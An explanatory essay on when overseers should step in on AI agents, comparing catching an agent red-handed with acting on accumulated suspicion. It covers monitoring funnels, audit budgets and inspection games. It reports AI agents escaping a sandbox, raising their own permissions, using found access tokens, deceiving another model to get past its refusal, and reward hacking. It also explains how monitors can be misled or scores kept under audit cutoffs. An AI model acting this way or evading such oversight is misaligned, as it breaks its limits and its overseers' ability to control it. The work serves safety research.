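# Catching an AI agent red-handed versus acting on accumulated suspicion

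## Two rules for stepping in, and what they assume

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. Some agents work for hours or days without a person approving each step, so their overseers have to decide when to interrupt. They can wait to catch an agent red-handed, which means seeing it make one unmistakable attempt at something forbidden. Or they can act once many weaker signs have added up, none of which would be enough alone. Safety researchers were writing about this choice in 2024, with future models in mind. By the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were facing it with models they already had.

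OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. The company had given an internal model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a method that was a clear improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model went by the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was working inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that blocked outside access. Earlier models gave up on the submission at this point, but this one found a way through after an hour.

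Suppose an overseer looks in halfway through that hour. The agent has disregarded an instruction, but a second set of instructions contradicts the first. It is trying to reach an outside website, which is where contest entries are supposed to go. It has kept going after being blocked, as a stubborn programmer might with a bad network connection. Each of these actions is odd but has an ordinary explanation. Should the overseer stop the run now or keep watching?

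The model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its entry. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Although the leak did little harm and arguably helped the contest, OpenAI could not undo it.

### What an overseer has to go on

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, consisting of the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Developers have far too many trajectories for people to read, so they use monitors, which are programs, usually other AI models, that read trajectories and give a suspicion score to a single action or a whole trajectory. A high enough score may lead to an audit, which is a close and costly examination by people or a more thorough system.

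Whether the monitor scores single actions or whole trajectories matters a good deal. In another run, the same OpenAI model took several steps to get past a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI presents this as a case where each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. That is a fair description of the actions, but the model also wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught the workaround more easily than the example suggests.

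Monitors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a high score for an innocent run, which interrupts a user or wastes an audit. OpenAI made the first version of its new trajectory monitoring deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. A miss is a low score for a run that deserved a high one. Anthropic tried several monitors on the record of a misconfigured cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. The monitors built to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A newer set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed it, because the reasoning led those monitors to the same false conclusion that the systems were simulated.

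How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is how common misbehaviour is before anyone has seen a signal. That rate seems to be low. In internal use of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety checks or launching helper agents with their permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a million responses would include 100 bad ones. A very good monitor that caught 99% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent ones would then flag 99 bad responses and about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be right.

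After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic ran a similar search of about 481 million transcripts, looking for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. A Claude model then reviewed those and found the four serious incidents the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

Safety researchers worry most about scheming, in which an agent deliberately works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Weak signs are hard to interpret because a scheming agent would prefer actions that have an innocent explanation. But an agent can also break a rule on purpose without scheming. The model that got around the scanner announced what it was doing, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's workarounds served the user's task and no goal of the model's own.

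### The two rules

Under the catch rule, an overseer intervenes at the first catch, meaning an observed action that, after investigation, is strong direct evidence of a deliberate forbidden attempt. The overseer records weaker signs but does not intervene because of them, however many accumulate.

Under the suspicion rule, the overseer gives every signal a weight, keeps a running total, and intervenes as soon as the total reaches a level fixed beforehand. If the weights so far are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and the level is T, the overseer steps in at the first n for which

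w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≥ T.

A sign that points towards innocence has a negative weight, so the total can fall as well as rise.

An agent that does a hundred slightly odd things but is never caught red-handed keeps running under the catch rule and may well be stopped under the suspicion rule. Conversely, if a long spell of good behaviour has pushed the total far below zero, one blatant act may not bring it back up to T, and an overseer who looked only at the total would let the act pass. In the speedrun case, an overseer following the catch rule would have stepped in only when the model broke out of the sandbox, while one following the suspicion rule might have stepped in during the hour before, depending on the weights and on T.

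Banks have long added up weak signs to spot card fraud, and courts do the same with circumstantial evidence. The catch rule, as applied to AI, comes from AI control, a line of research on how to use models safely even if they might be scheming. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made catching a goal in its own right in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*. They started from the familiar worry that safety measures need to fail only once, at a bad moment, for a model to do something irreversible. They then argued that the model is in a similar position, because one failed attempt exposes it. Its overseers can then stop using it, or study the attempt and guard against the next. So a developer judging a safety plan should count a catch as a success, just like a deployment without a catastrophe.

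This was still a plan for later in April 2024, when Daniel Filan asked the two researchers about it on episode 27 of the interview podcast AXRP. Shlegeris thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, was "incredibly unlikely" to be scheming, partly because its answers about how to seize power were not very smart. Filan suggested that the baseline response to catching an AI would be to stop using it. Greenblatt agreed, and also wanted the developer to tell the world, since other companies would probably be running models in a similar state.

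### What each rule takes for granted

The catch rule is safe only if the agent does something unmistakable before it does serious damage. In its essay, Redwood Research makes this an explicit condition, requiring developers to ensure that a model cannot "escape" without taking at least one step that is clearly deliberate. (Escape means any act that is hard to reverse, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers.) Redwood thinks developers can probably manage this for escapes, but is less sure about a model that does harm through many small actions, such as slowly gaining influence. Perhaps no single action would be clearly deliberate and only the overall pattern would reveal what the model was doing, in which case developers following a pure catch rule would never step in.

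The rule also assumes that someone will act when a model is caught. In its essay, Redwood expects many people with a stake in the model to oppose shutting it down, and recommends that developers commit themselves in advance. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, a later Redwood Research post, considers developers who knowingly keep deploying a scheming model.

The suspicion rule has different weak points. A simple running total works only if the signals are independent evidence, and in the speedrun case they were not. A single mistake, putting the contest's instructions above OpenAI's, could explain the wrong destination, the attempts to get online and some of the persistence, so an overseer who counted these separately would overstate the evidence. The rule also needs a weight for each signal, based on how much more often it appears when an agent is misbehaving than when it is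 not. When misbehavior is rare, there are few bad runs from which to estimate this.

Overseers also have to decide whether to add up suspicion over one run or over every run of the same model. The training of Claude Mythos Preview shows why this matters. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February that the model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. One such note in one run would be a quirk, but Anthropic read the notes and disclaimers across many tasks as signs of reward hacking, where a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. It discarded three days of training without having to find a single damning act first.

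### Interventions, from mild to severe

Stepping in can mean anything from refusing one command to halting the training of new models. Roughly in order of severity, overseers can do the following:

1. Block an action. In August 2026 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, which watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs.
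2. End a run. The same classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's trajectory monitor has a gentler version: it pauses the session, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
3. Pause a model, so that all its runs stop for a time. OpenAI did this with the model from the speedrun, then built new tests and monitoring and restored limited access.
4. Withdraw a model from use. OpenAI did something close to this after agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible, meaning the learned numbers that make the model what it is.
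5. Stop training. After the same incident OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs, and Anthropic, after incidents of its own, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The order is only rough. Discarding three days of training, as Anthropic did in February, is a far smaller step than withdrawing a product people depend on.

Developers can also leave the model alone and change what it can reach. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed runs in which Claude models had overstepped on real websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one of them. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to work out where a photo was taken. The model tried to check its guesses against a government property map but could not click the map's links as a person would,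 so it used access tokens it had found to get the data directly from the map's server. As with the speedrun, each step could have an ordinary explanation. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its cybersecurity incidents, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This response was broad but mild for the models themselves, and it was based more on a pattern across runs than on the severity of any one run.

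### Using both rules

Overseers can use different rules for different interventions. They can investigate or take mild, reversible measures on suspicion alone, but withdraw a model only after catching it red-handed. Greenblatt described roughly this arrangement to Filan. A suspicious action goes to a person for a closer look. If it still seems problematic, the command does not run, and other AIs may be paused too. If the concern escalates further, the developer shuts the AIs down and studies the case until it can conclude that the model acted badly on purpose. Because human reviewers are scarce, he pictured them seeing something like 0.1% of actions.

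In practice, the catch rule almost has to start from suspicion. Redwood Research wants developers to be extremely confident before they call something a catch, and expects that to take a huge investigation after a series of smaller ones. Developers will usually open the first of these because of a sign that proves nothing by itself.

Halfway through the speedrun model's hour, an overseer had no good grounds for withdrawing it. Pausing the session would have required only a short answer from the user, that the results should go to Slack and nowhere else.

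The combination depends on people taking weak signs seriously when a monitor passes them on. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' flags about faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

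## What counts as catching an agent in the act

Catching an agent may lead its developer to withdraw a valuable model, so "catching" needs a stricter meaning than "the agent did something bad". Redwood Research's essay on catching AIs says that developers have caught their model when they find inputs on which they can demonstrate that it is far more likely to take catastrophic actions than it would be if it were not looking for chances to do so.

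An input is all the information a model has received when it acts, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions, and a developer can rerun it many times and count how often each action occurs. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups in the middle of a long job. If it does so in only one of 10,000 reruns from the same point, the deletion was probably a fluke. If it does so in 3,000, the deletion was not a fluke, but it could still be a mistake, because a model that misreads an ambiguous instruction may misread it the same way every time. The developer therefore also has to estimate, with no existing figure to consult, how often a merely careless or confused model would delete the backups.

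Redwood is concerned with catastrophes, but most of the incidents of 2026 were much less serious. It makes sense to relax only the severity condition and count any deliberate attempt to do something forbidden, however minor.

The model caught has to be the one the developer has deployed or is about to deploy. A sibling model trained the same way might make its attempts differently, so studying those attempts would help less in stopping the deployed model's next one. Redwood accepts that catching a sibling could still justify a shutdown or help persuade outsiders.

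Redwood demands extreme confidence partly because frequent false alarms would make it impractical for developers to promise a shutdown in advance. If a developer investigates 200 innocent but suspicious cases a year and wrongly confirms 1% of them, it will shut down a good model about twice a year. If it wrongly confirms one in 10,000, that will happen about once in 50 years. Outsiders also need evidence that withstands scrutiny, and experiments that start from a supposed catch will mislead researchers if the original action was an accident.

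An attempt can fail without anyone catching it. A safeguard may block a command without alerting a person, or a plan that needs several copies of the model may fail because one copy does not cooperate. In either case, the developer is safe for the moment but has learned nothing about the model.

### The act, the knowledge, the intent and the goal

An investigator may want to prove any of four things: that the agent did the act, that it knew the act was forbidden, that it did it on purpose, and that it has a lasting goal that it hides from its overseers. Catching the agent in the act can prove the first three but not the fourth.

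Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected cases that help to separate these. They searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, used language models to filter and score about 3.4 million posts, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The evidence came from users, some of whom may have doctored a screenshot or left out context, so even the act is not always certain. Developers who have their own logs can be more certain of what the agent did.

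The severity of the harm is a poor guide to whether an overseer has caught an agent in the act. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs, but it seems to have misunderstood the request. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in a read-only mode, noted this restriction in its reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. This did far less harm than wiping a drive, but it is much better evidence of a deliberate forbidden act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incompetence could explain many of the more severe harms in their collection of incidents.

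The Codex case also shows how to prove knowledge and intent. The agent acknowledged the rule and then took a step that makes sense only as a way around it. An agent's actions are better evidence than its written reasoning, which does not always reflect what produced them. If an agent tries a command, reads the refusal and gets the same result another way, that is good evidence of both knowledge and intent. Intent here means that the agent chose its steps because they would lead to a particular result, and would have chosen different steps if those had led to that result instead. This definition does not require a theory of machine minds.

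A hidden goal is much harder to prove. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was trying to transcribe a video for a user when another model, Gemini, refused to help. Claude Code reworded its request, presenting the transcript as an aid for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Claude Code knowingly used deception to get around the refusal, but it did so to complete the user's task, and nothing in the incident suggests a goal that lasted beyond that task. To show a hidden goal, an investigator would need to find the agent pursuing the same aim in other tasks, including some where doing so didn't help the user.

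Redwood's essay is not quite consistent about what a catch shows. Its main text describes a catch as strong direct evidence that the model is a schemer, but an appendix correctly acknowledges that a model might do something clearly and intentionally bad for a less worrying reason. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that people usually infer underlying alignment from observed behaviour without saying so, and rarely examine the inference. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compares research on scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a hidden goal from one catch. It has less force against the claim that an agent got around a block on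 purpose, because a single well-documented case can establish that.

### One attack or many small acts

Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, describes two ways a model's behaviour could reveal that it is working against its developer. The model might attack, taking a single action that investigators can recognise as an attempt to cause an unacceptable outcome. Or it might show a pattern over many actions, such as slightly distorting research results or repeatedly making choices that leave software less secure. Redwood has called these acute and chronic failures. Only an attack lets the overseer catch the model red-handed. Shlegeris mostly discusses attacks because he finds the slow pattern much more confusing to reason about.

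Suppose an honest agent leaves a security flaw in 2% of the changes it makes to a program, and a saboteur leaves one in 4%. After 500 changes, the honest agent will have left about 10 flaws and the saboteur about 20. No single flaw would count as catching the saboteur in the act, because each looks like one an honest agent would leave, and even close examination wouldn't show which were deliberate.

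The total does show that something is wrong, if the investigator knows that honest agents leave flaws at a rate of 2%. For a new model on an unfamiliar kind of task, he probably doesn't. Even if he does, a careless agent could also leave flaws in 4% of its changes. To tell sabotage from carelessness, he would have to find a pattern in the flaws, such as a concentration in code that protects something valuable, or in work done when nobody is reviewing it.

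Deliberate misbehavior by an AI agent can be hard to tell from carelessness, which is common. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. He calls this misalignment in a mundane sense. An overseer who treated every inflated progress report as part of a plot would soon have to stop using agents, but one who got used to ignoring the inflation would be poorly placed to notice a model that inflated its reports for a purpose.

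### Preparation and attempt in criminal law

Courts have long had to decide how far a person must go before the law can punish an uncompleted crime. They punish attempts, but not intention or preparation alone.

In a 1902 textbook, and as a judge in 1924, the New Zealand jurist John Salmond held that conduct becomes a criminal attempt only at a late stage, when the act itself shows its criminal purpose. If the act looks innocent, outside evidence of the purpose cannot make it an attempt. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a note in a New Zealand law review, describes a man who climbed into someone else's car, admittedly to steal the battery. He was not guilty of attempted theft because a person might climb into a car for an innocent reason. When the note appeared, a bill before New Zealand's parliament proposed to drop the requirement that the act itself show its purpose.

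The American Law Institute drew the line earlier in its model statute for US states. Under *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, a person is guilty once he purposely takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose, but it does not have to reveal that purpose by itself. Scouting the scene or carrying tools that have no lawful use there can be enough.

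In *United States v. Jackson* (1977), the Second Circuit upheld three men's convictions for attempted robbery of a Brooklyn bank, although they had never begun to rob it. An accomplice had told the FBI about the plan. One morning, FBI agents watched a car with a cardboard number plate circle the block and park several times, while one man stood outside the bank drinking coffee and another worked under the bonnet. The men noticed the agents and drove off. The FBI found two loaded sawn-off shotguns, masks and handcuffs in the car. Under Salmond's test, the weapons and disguises might have been enough for a conviction, but drinking coffee and circling the block would not have been.

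The American test can reach even more ambiguous conduct. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), a man took $650 from an undercover officer to fetch an ounce of heroin and came back an hour later with the money and no heroin. The court upheld his conviction for attempted distribution. His statements in the bar had made his purpose clear, and taking the money was the step that backed them up.

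An agent that is only preparing would almost never meet Salmond's test. Before acting, it might list its permissions, read settings files, check which machines it can reach and save notes, but a competent agent does all of this on ordinary jobs. The Model Penal Code's examples need care for the same reason. Few people have an innocent reason to scout a bank, but agents usually start work by scouting a computer system. Under the Code, an overseer could treat the preparation as an attempt only with separate evidence of its purpose, and only if the preparation closely fitted that purpose.

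The evidence of an agent's purpose will often be its written reasoning. Salmond wanted acts, not words alone, to reveal the purpose, so an overseer who followed him strictly would have to wait for a break-in even after reading a complete plan for it. That approach ignores some of the best evidence available. But both people and models write plans they never carry out. The Code's requirement of words plus an act that supports them suits agents better than requiring either alone.

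The commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt*, a statute based largely on the Code, explains why the law steps in early. The law is concerned more with the dangerous disposition that the conduct reveals than with how close the crime came to succeeding. Overseers of AI have even more reason to focus on disposition, since a model carries it into every other run. The commentary also says that someone who shoots a tree stump, believing it is a living person, is guilty of attempted murder. By the same reasoning, an agent that attacks a decoy it takes for a real system has made an attempt. An agent that attacks a real system it takes for a simulation may not have made one, which is why intent was in dispute in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

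The line can be in different places for different offences. According to a criminal law treatise, *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, courts will call something an attempt earlier when the threatened crime is more serious and the evidence proves intent more clearly.

### A password found, copied and used

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a billing report and forbids it to use any account but its own. While looking for the fault, the agent opens a settings file and finds an administrator's password for the payroll system. It copies the password into its notes and, an hour later, uses it to log in to payroll.

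| What the agent does | Unequivocal on its face? | Substantial step? | A catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the password | No | No | No |
| Copies it without giving a reason | No | No | No |
| Copies it after writing that it will log in to payroll later, despite the rule | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Logs in to payroll with it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it knew the rule |

Finding the password is part of the job, and although copying it is odd, the agent may want to warn the user that the file exposes it. If the agent has written that it means to log in later despite the rule, the copying is evidence of that intent and becomes a substantial step. It is still not a catch by Redwood's standard, because the case depends on one passage of reasoning that the agent might never have acted on. An overseer could sensibly have changed the password as soon as the agent found it, without waiting for a catch.

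Logging in to payroll is itself the forbidden act. Investigators would still have to check that the agent knew the rule, because an agent can lose track of its initial instructions during a long job. If the rule was still in its context, they can conclude that it broke the rule knowingly and on purpose, but not that it wanted anything from payroll beyond a figure for the billing report.

Suppose instead that the agent writes down its plan, copies the password and never logs in. Under the Model Penal Code, giving up is a defence only if it is complete and voluntary. It does not count if the person stopped because the risk of detection had gone up, or decided to wait for a better moment. An overseer reading this trajectory should want to know why the agent stopped. It is reassuring if the agent had worked out that the rule covered payroll after all, but not if it had just noticed that the payroll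 system records every login.

### Evidence that is not a catch

Developers can also learn worrying things about a model without seeing it attempt anything forbidden in ordinary use. They may examine its internal workings, for instance with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a state such as deception from the numbers inside the model. The model may confess or behave badly in an artificial test, or closely related models may turn out to be schemers. Redwood Research ranks all of these below an observed attack.

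Shlegeris mainly argues that a schemer's actions are the only evidence guaranteed to expose it. A model that intends to attack must eventually do something an honest model would not. A probe might not work, and another model might not be caught scheming first. He adds that examples of actual attacks help a developer stop later ones and are easier for other people to understand.

Greenblatt develops this last point in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. He imagines a method that reads a model's internals and indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method, he doubts that people would take costly measures based on this result if they still couldn't see, after an explanation, how the action would lead to those consequences.

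A model that tends to agree with its user may confess to something it did not do. In one of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an AI agent had recommended a design that kept it in charge of other components. When the user challenged the recommendation, the agent attributed it to a "control bias", and that admission is the main evidence of its motive. Courts can be wary of confessions too. The notes to a Hawaii statute describe an appeal in which the court reversed a conviction for attempted sexual assault because the defendant's confession was the only evidence that the crime had taken place.

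An artificial test may cause the behaviour it is meant to detect. Shlegeris gives the example of somehow convincing a model that its safeguards are off on Sundays, then seeing it try to escape when it believes it is Sunday. Whatever convinced the model might also have made it scheme. The problem is worse with strings of random text or direct changes to a model's internals, because a determined search may find some way to make almost any model misbehave. An artificial test can still catch a model in the act. Redwood would give more weight to an input that took little searching to find and resembles the model's normal work, and it suggests turning some real inputs into fake chances to escape. Good results need the same scrutiny as bad ones. According to another Redwood Research post, a clean result before deployment is evidence about a model's motives only if the test would reliably have detected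 misalignment.

Misconduct by similar models is evidence about the base rate. If three models trained in nearly the same way have all turned out to be schemers, it would be foolish to give the fourth the benefit of the doubt, even if nobody has seen it do anything wrong. Models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave like schemers are weaker evidence, because they may not resemble models that become schemers without such training.

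There is a good case against treating this evidence as inferior. Greenblatt's argument is about what will persuade people, and a claim can be true without being persuasive. A developer who has a suspicious probe reading, a confession and a history of scheming in the same family of models may have better grounds for worry than one who has seen a single odd login. Waiting for an attack also means letting the model try one. Shlegeris's argument that a schemer must eventually give itself away does not cover a model that does harm only through small acts, which is where overseers most need other evidence.

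Readings of a model's internals might also help identify its hidden goal, which catching it in the act does not settle. Greenblatt thinks they could support or undermine a particular explanation of something the model has already done, such as sabotaging research, provided the case does not depend too heavily on them. They could also lead investigators to inputs on which the model does something recognisably bad. He suggests that developers could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a given reading, so that they would not have to win the argument for acting after the probe fires.

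## Spending a limited number of audits

An investigator can weigh an agent's acts and reasoning only after someone opens the right trajectory, so what developers catch depends heavily on where they look. The audit budget is the number or share of actions or trajectories they have the resources to audit.

The number of audits can be small. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, says that about 50 trajectories a week reached researchers for manual review.

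### The monitoring funnel

Developers stretch the budget with a funnel, in which each stage costs more per trajectory than the one before and handles fewer of them:

1. A cheap monitor scores everything. It can be a small language model, a set of rules, or a classifier that reads the numbers inside the agent's model as it works.
2. A costlier monitor, usually a stronger language model with more context, reads whatever the cheap one flags and discards most of it.
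3. People audit the remainder.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a funnel that monitors an agent while it runs. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof against the agent, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

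Anthropic's main funnel checks transcripts afterwards, and its first stage covered only part of the material. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor covered all the extended reasoning from common agent set-ups. Another, which also had access to the prompts, covered 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and 0.02% of the rest. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened where coverage was 0.2%.

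How much a developer can learn from a 0.2% sample depends on whether it samples whole runs or single exchanges. If it samples whole runs, it has a one in 500 chance of reading any given run. If it samples single exchanges, it will read about two from a run of 1,000, but it still has only a one in 500 chance of reading the one exchange in which an agent attacks something.

A funnel also misses some bad trajectories at every stage. If the cheap monitor flags 90% of them and the more expensive one passes 90% of those on to human reviewers, the reviewers will see only 81%, however carefully they read.

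### Finding 100 bad trajectories in a million

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 trajectories, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor that flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The monitor flags 90 bad trajectories and 9,999 good ones, so less than 1% of the 10,089 flagged trajectories are bad.

Such a monitor is still very useful. If the developer has 1,000 audits and picks trajectories at random from the whole million, it will find 0.1 bad ones on average, so nine times out of ten it will find none. If it picks at random from the flagged trajectories instead, it will find about nine.

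If a second, more expensive monitor passes on 90% of the bad trajectories it reads and 2% of the good ones, 81 bad trajectories and about 200 good ones remain. That is few enough for people to audit them all.

| What people audit | Number of audits | Bad trajectories found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of everything | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A random sample of what the cheap monitor flags | 1,000 | 9 |
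| Everything the costlier monitor passes on | 281 | 81 |

The last row is optimistic because it applies the 2% false-alarm rate for ordinary trajectories to ones the cheap monitor has already flagged. Whatever made the cheap monitor wrongly flag a good trajectory may well mislead the more expensive monitor too, so its false-alarm rate on these could be much higher.

The base rate also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.01% of responses for getting around restrictions, close to the example above. The rate was below 0.0002%, or two in a million, for clear dishonesty and for unauthorised data transfers. If only two of the million trajectories were bad, 1,000 audits of flagged trajectories would find 0.18 of them on average. These rates come from monitoring, so they leave out whatever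 the monitors missed.

### Trusted monitoring

A developer worried about scheming has a reason not to rely on its best model as the monitor. If the agent is scheming, another copy of the same model may be too, which would make its clean verdicts worthless. Trusted monitoring means using a model that the developer believes is not working against it, usually one weaker than the agent. Its weakness is often the main reason to trust it, since a model that plans poorly is unlikely to carry out a sophisticated deception. Weaker models also tend to be cheaper, so the developer can afford to have them read more.

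But a weaker model understands less of what it reads. It may not notice that a small change to a program opens a security hole, and it may accept an explanation that a better reader would question.

An agent's explanations can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor built on the older model Claude Opus 4.8 on the records of the company's cybersecurity incidents. In the run where Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that real systems were simulated, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

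Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not have worked in every case. In another incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems and later wrote about the harm. The same monitor would have flagged that run, but probably only because of what the model wrote, since it flagged none of the actions or their results. A developer could score each trajectory both with and without the reasoning and keep the higher score. This would catch both kinds of case, but it would nearly double the cost of running the monitor and produce more false alarms.

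If a developer keeps using an old monitor because it is trusted, the monitor will understand less and less of what agents do as they improve. One compromise is to add a stronger, less trusted model that can send extra trajectories to people for audit but can't cancel the trusted model's flags. If the stronger model is dishonest, it can still waste audits.

### Choosing what to audit

Suppose a monitor scores every action from 0 to 100. One agent behaves normally for 199 actions and attacks once. Another takes 200 actions, each slightly suspicious. A third takes 1,000 ordinary actions on an innocent job.

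| Run | Highest single score | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack in 200 actions | 90 | 488 | 2.4 |
| Slow pattern over 200 actions | 6 | 1,200 | 6 |
| Innocent job of 1,000 actions | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

An overseer who audits the run with the highest single score will find the attack but miss the slow pattern, because no single action in the slow pattern looks bad.

Ranking by total score puts the slow pattern above the attack, but it puts the innocent job above both because that job is long. Dividing the total by the number of actions corrects this and puts the slow pattern first. However, it also hides attacks in long runs. One action with a score of 90 among 999 ordinary ones would raise the average only from 2 to about 2.1. A better way of combining the scores would help, but an overseer looking for both kinds of misbehaviour should still rank runs by their highest score as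 well as by some kind of total.

Random audits are unlikely to catch a single attack. If one run in a million contains the attack, 100 random audits have a one in 10,000 chance of including that run. They are much more likely to catch behavior that recurs across many runs. If an agent distorts its results in 5% of its runs, 100 random audits will include about five of those runs on average, with less than a 1% chance of including none. Auditors may still not recognize the pattern, because each distortion can pass for an ordinary mistake. They would need to compare runs by the same model on similar tasks.

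Random audits also let an overseer find what the monitor misses, because they include low-scoring trajectories that no one would read if people audited only the high-scoring ones.

A mixture might give 700 of 1,000 audits to the highest single scores, 200 to the highest totals and 100 to trajectories picked at random. In the example of a million trajectories, moving 100 audits from the flagged group to random picks from the whole million loses just under one catch on average.

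### Why some audits should be unpredictable

If an overseer always audits the 1,000 highest scores, an agent that understands the monitor can misbehave safely by keeping its score just below the cutoff. Inspectors of all kinds face this problem, and game theorists have studied it since the 1960s, initially for arms control. In their inspection game, an inspector cannot check everything and the other side wants to cheat where the inspector won't check.

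In a simple version, the agent either obeys a rule or breaks it, and the overseer either audits or does not. Obeying gains the agent nothing. Breaking the rule gains it g if there is no audit and costs it L if there is one. If the overseer audits with probability p, breaking the rule is worth

(1 − p)g − pL

to the agent on average. This is positive whenever p is below g/(g + L).

The overseer loses c by running an audit and a larger amount, h, when a violation goes ahead unaudited. If the agent breaks the rule with probability q, the overseer loses qh on average by skipping the audit, so auditing is worthwhile only when q is above c/h.

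If the overseer always audits, the agent will obey and the audits will be wasted. If the overseer then stops auditing, the agent will start breaking the rule, and auditing will be worthwhile again. Both sides therefore choose at random in the game's equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The overseer audits with probability g/(g + L), and the agent breaks the rule with probability c/h.

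An overseer does better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. Auditing slightly more often than g/(g + L) makes obeying the agent's best choice every time. If the agent's loss from getting caught (L) is 99 times its gain from success (g), a rate just above 1% is enough. If auditors recognise only half the violations they look at, the rate needs to be just over 2%.

The agent can therefore know the sampling rate, provided it can't tell which runs the overseer will pick. Anthropic's disclosures fit this fairly well. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company published its sampling rates but withheld details of specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

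People alone could rarely audit often enough to deter an agent. If they audit 100 random trajectories out of a million, each has a 0.01% chance of being audited, which would deter only an agent for which getting caught is about 10,000 times as bad as success is good. Randomising earlier in the funnel makes more sense. Sending a random 1% of the unflagged trajectories to the more expensive monitor would roughly double that monitor's work, but it would give every trajectory a realistic chance of a second reading.

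The game assumes an agent that weighs the risk of getting caught. The threat of an audit does not restrain an agent that is merely reckless or confused, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its cybersecurity incidents. No audit rate that overseers can sustain will deter an agent that expects to gain enough from a single success. Where one success would be catastrophic, overseers need to check every relevant action before it runs.

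### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look further.

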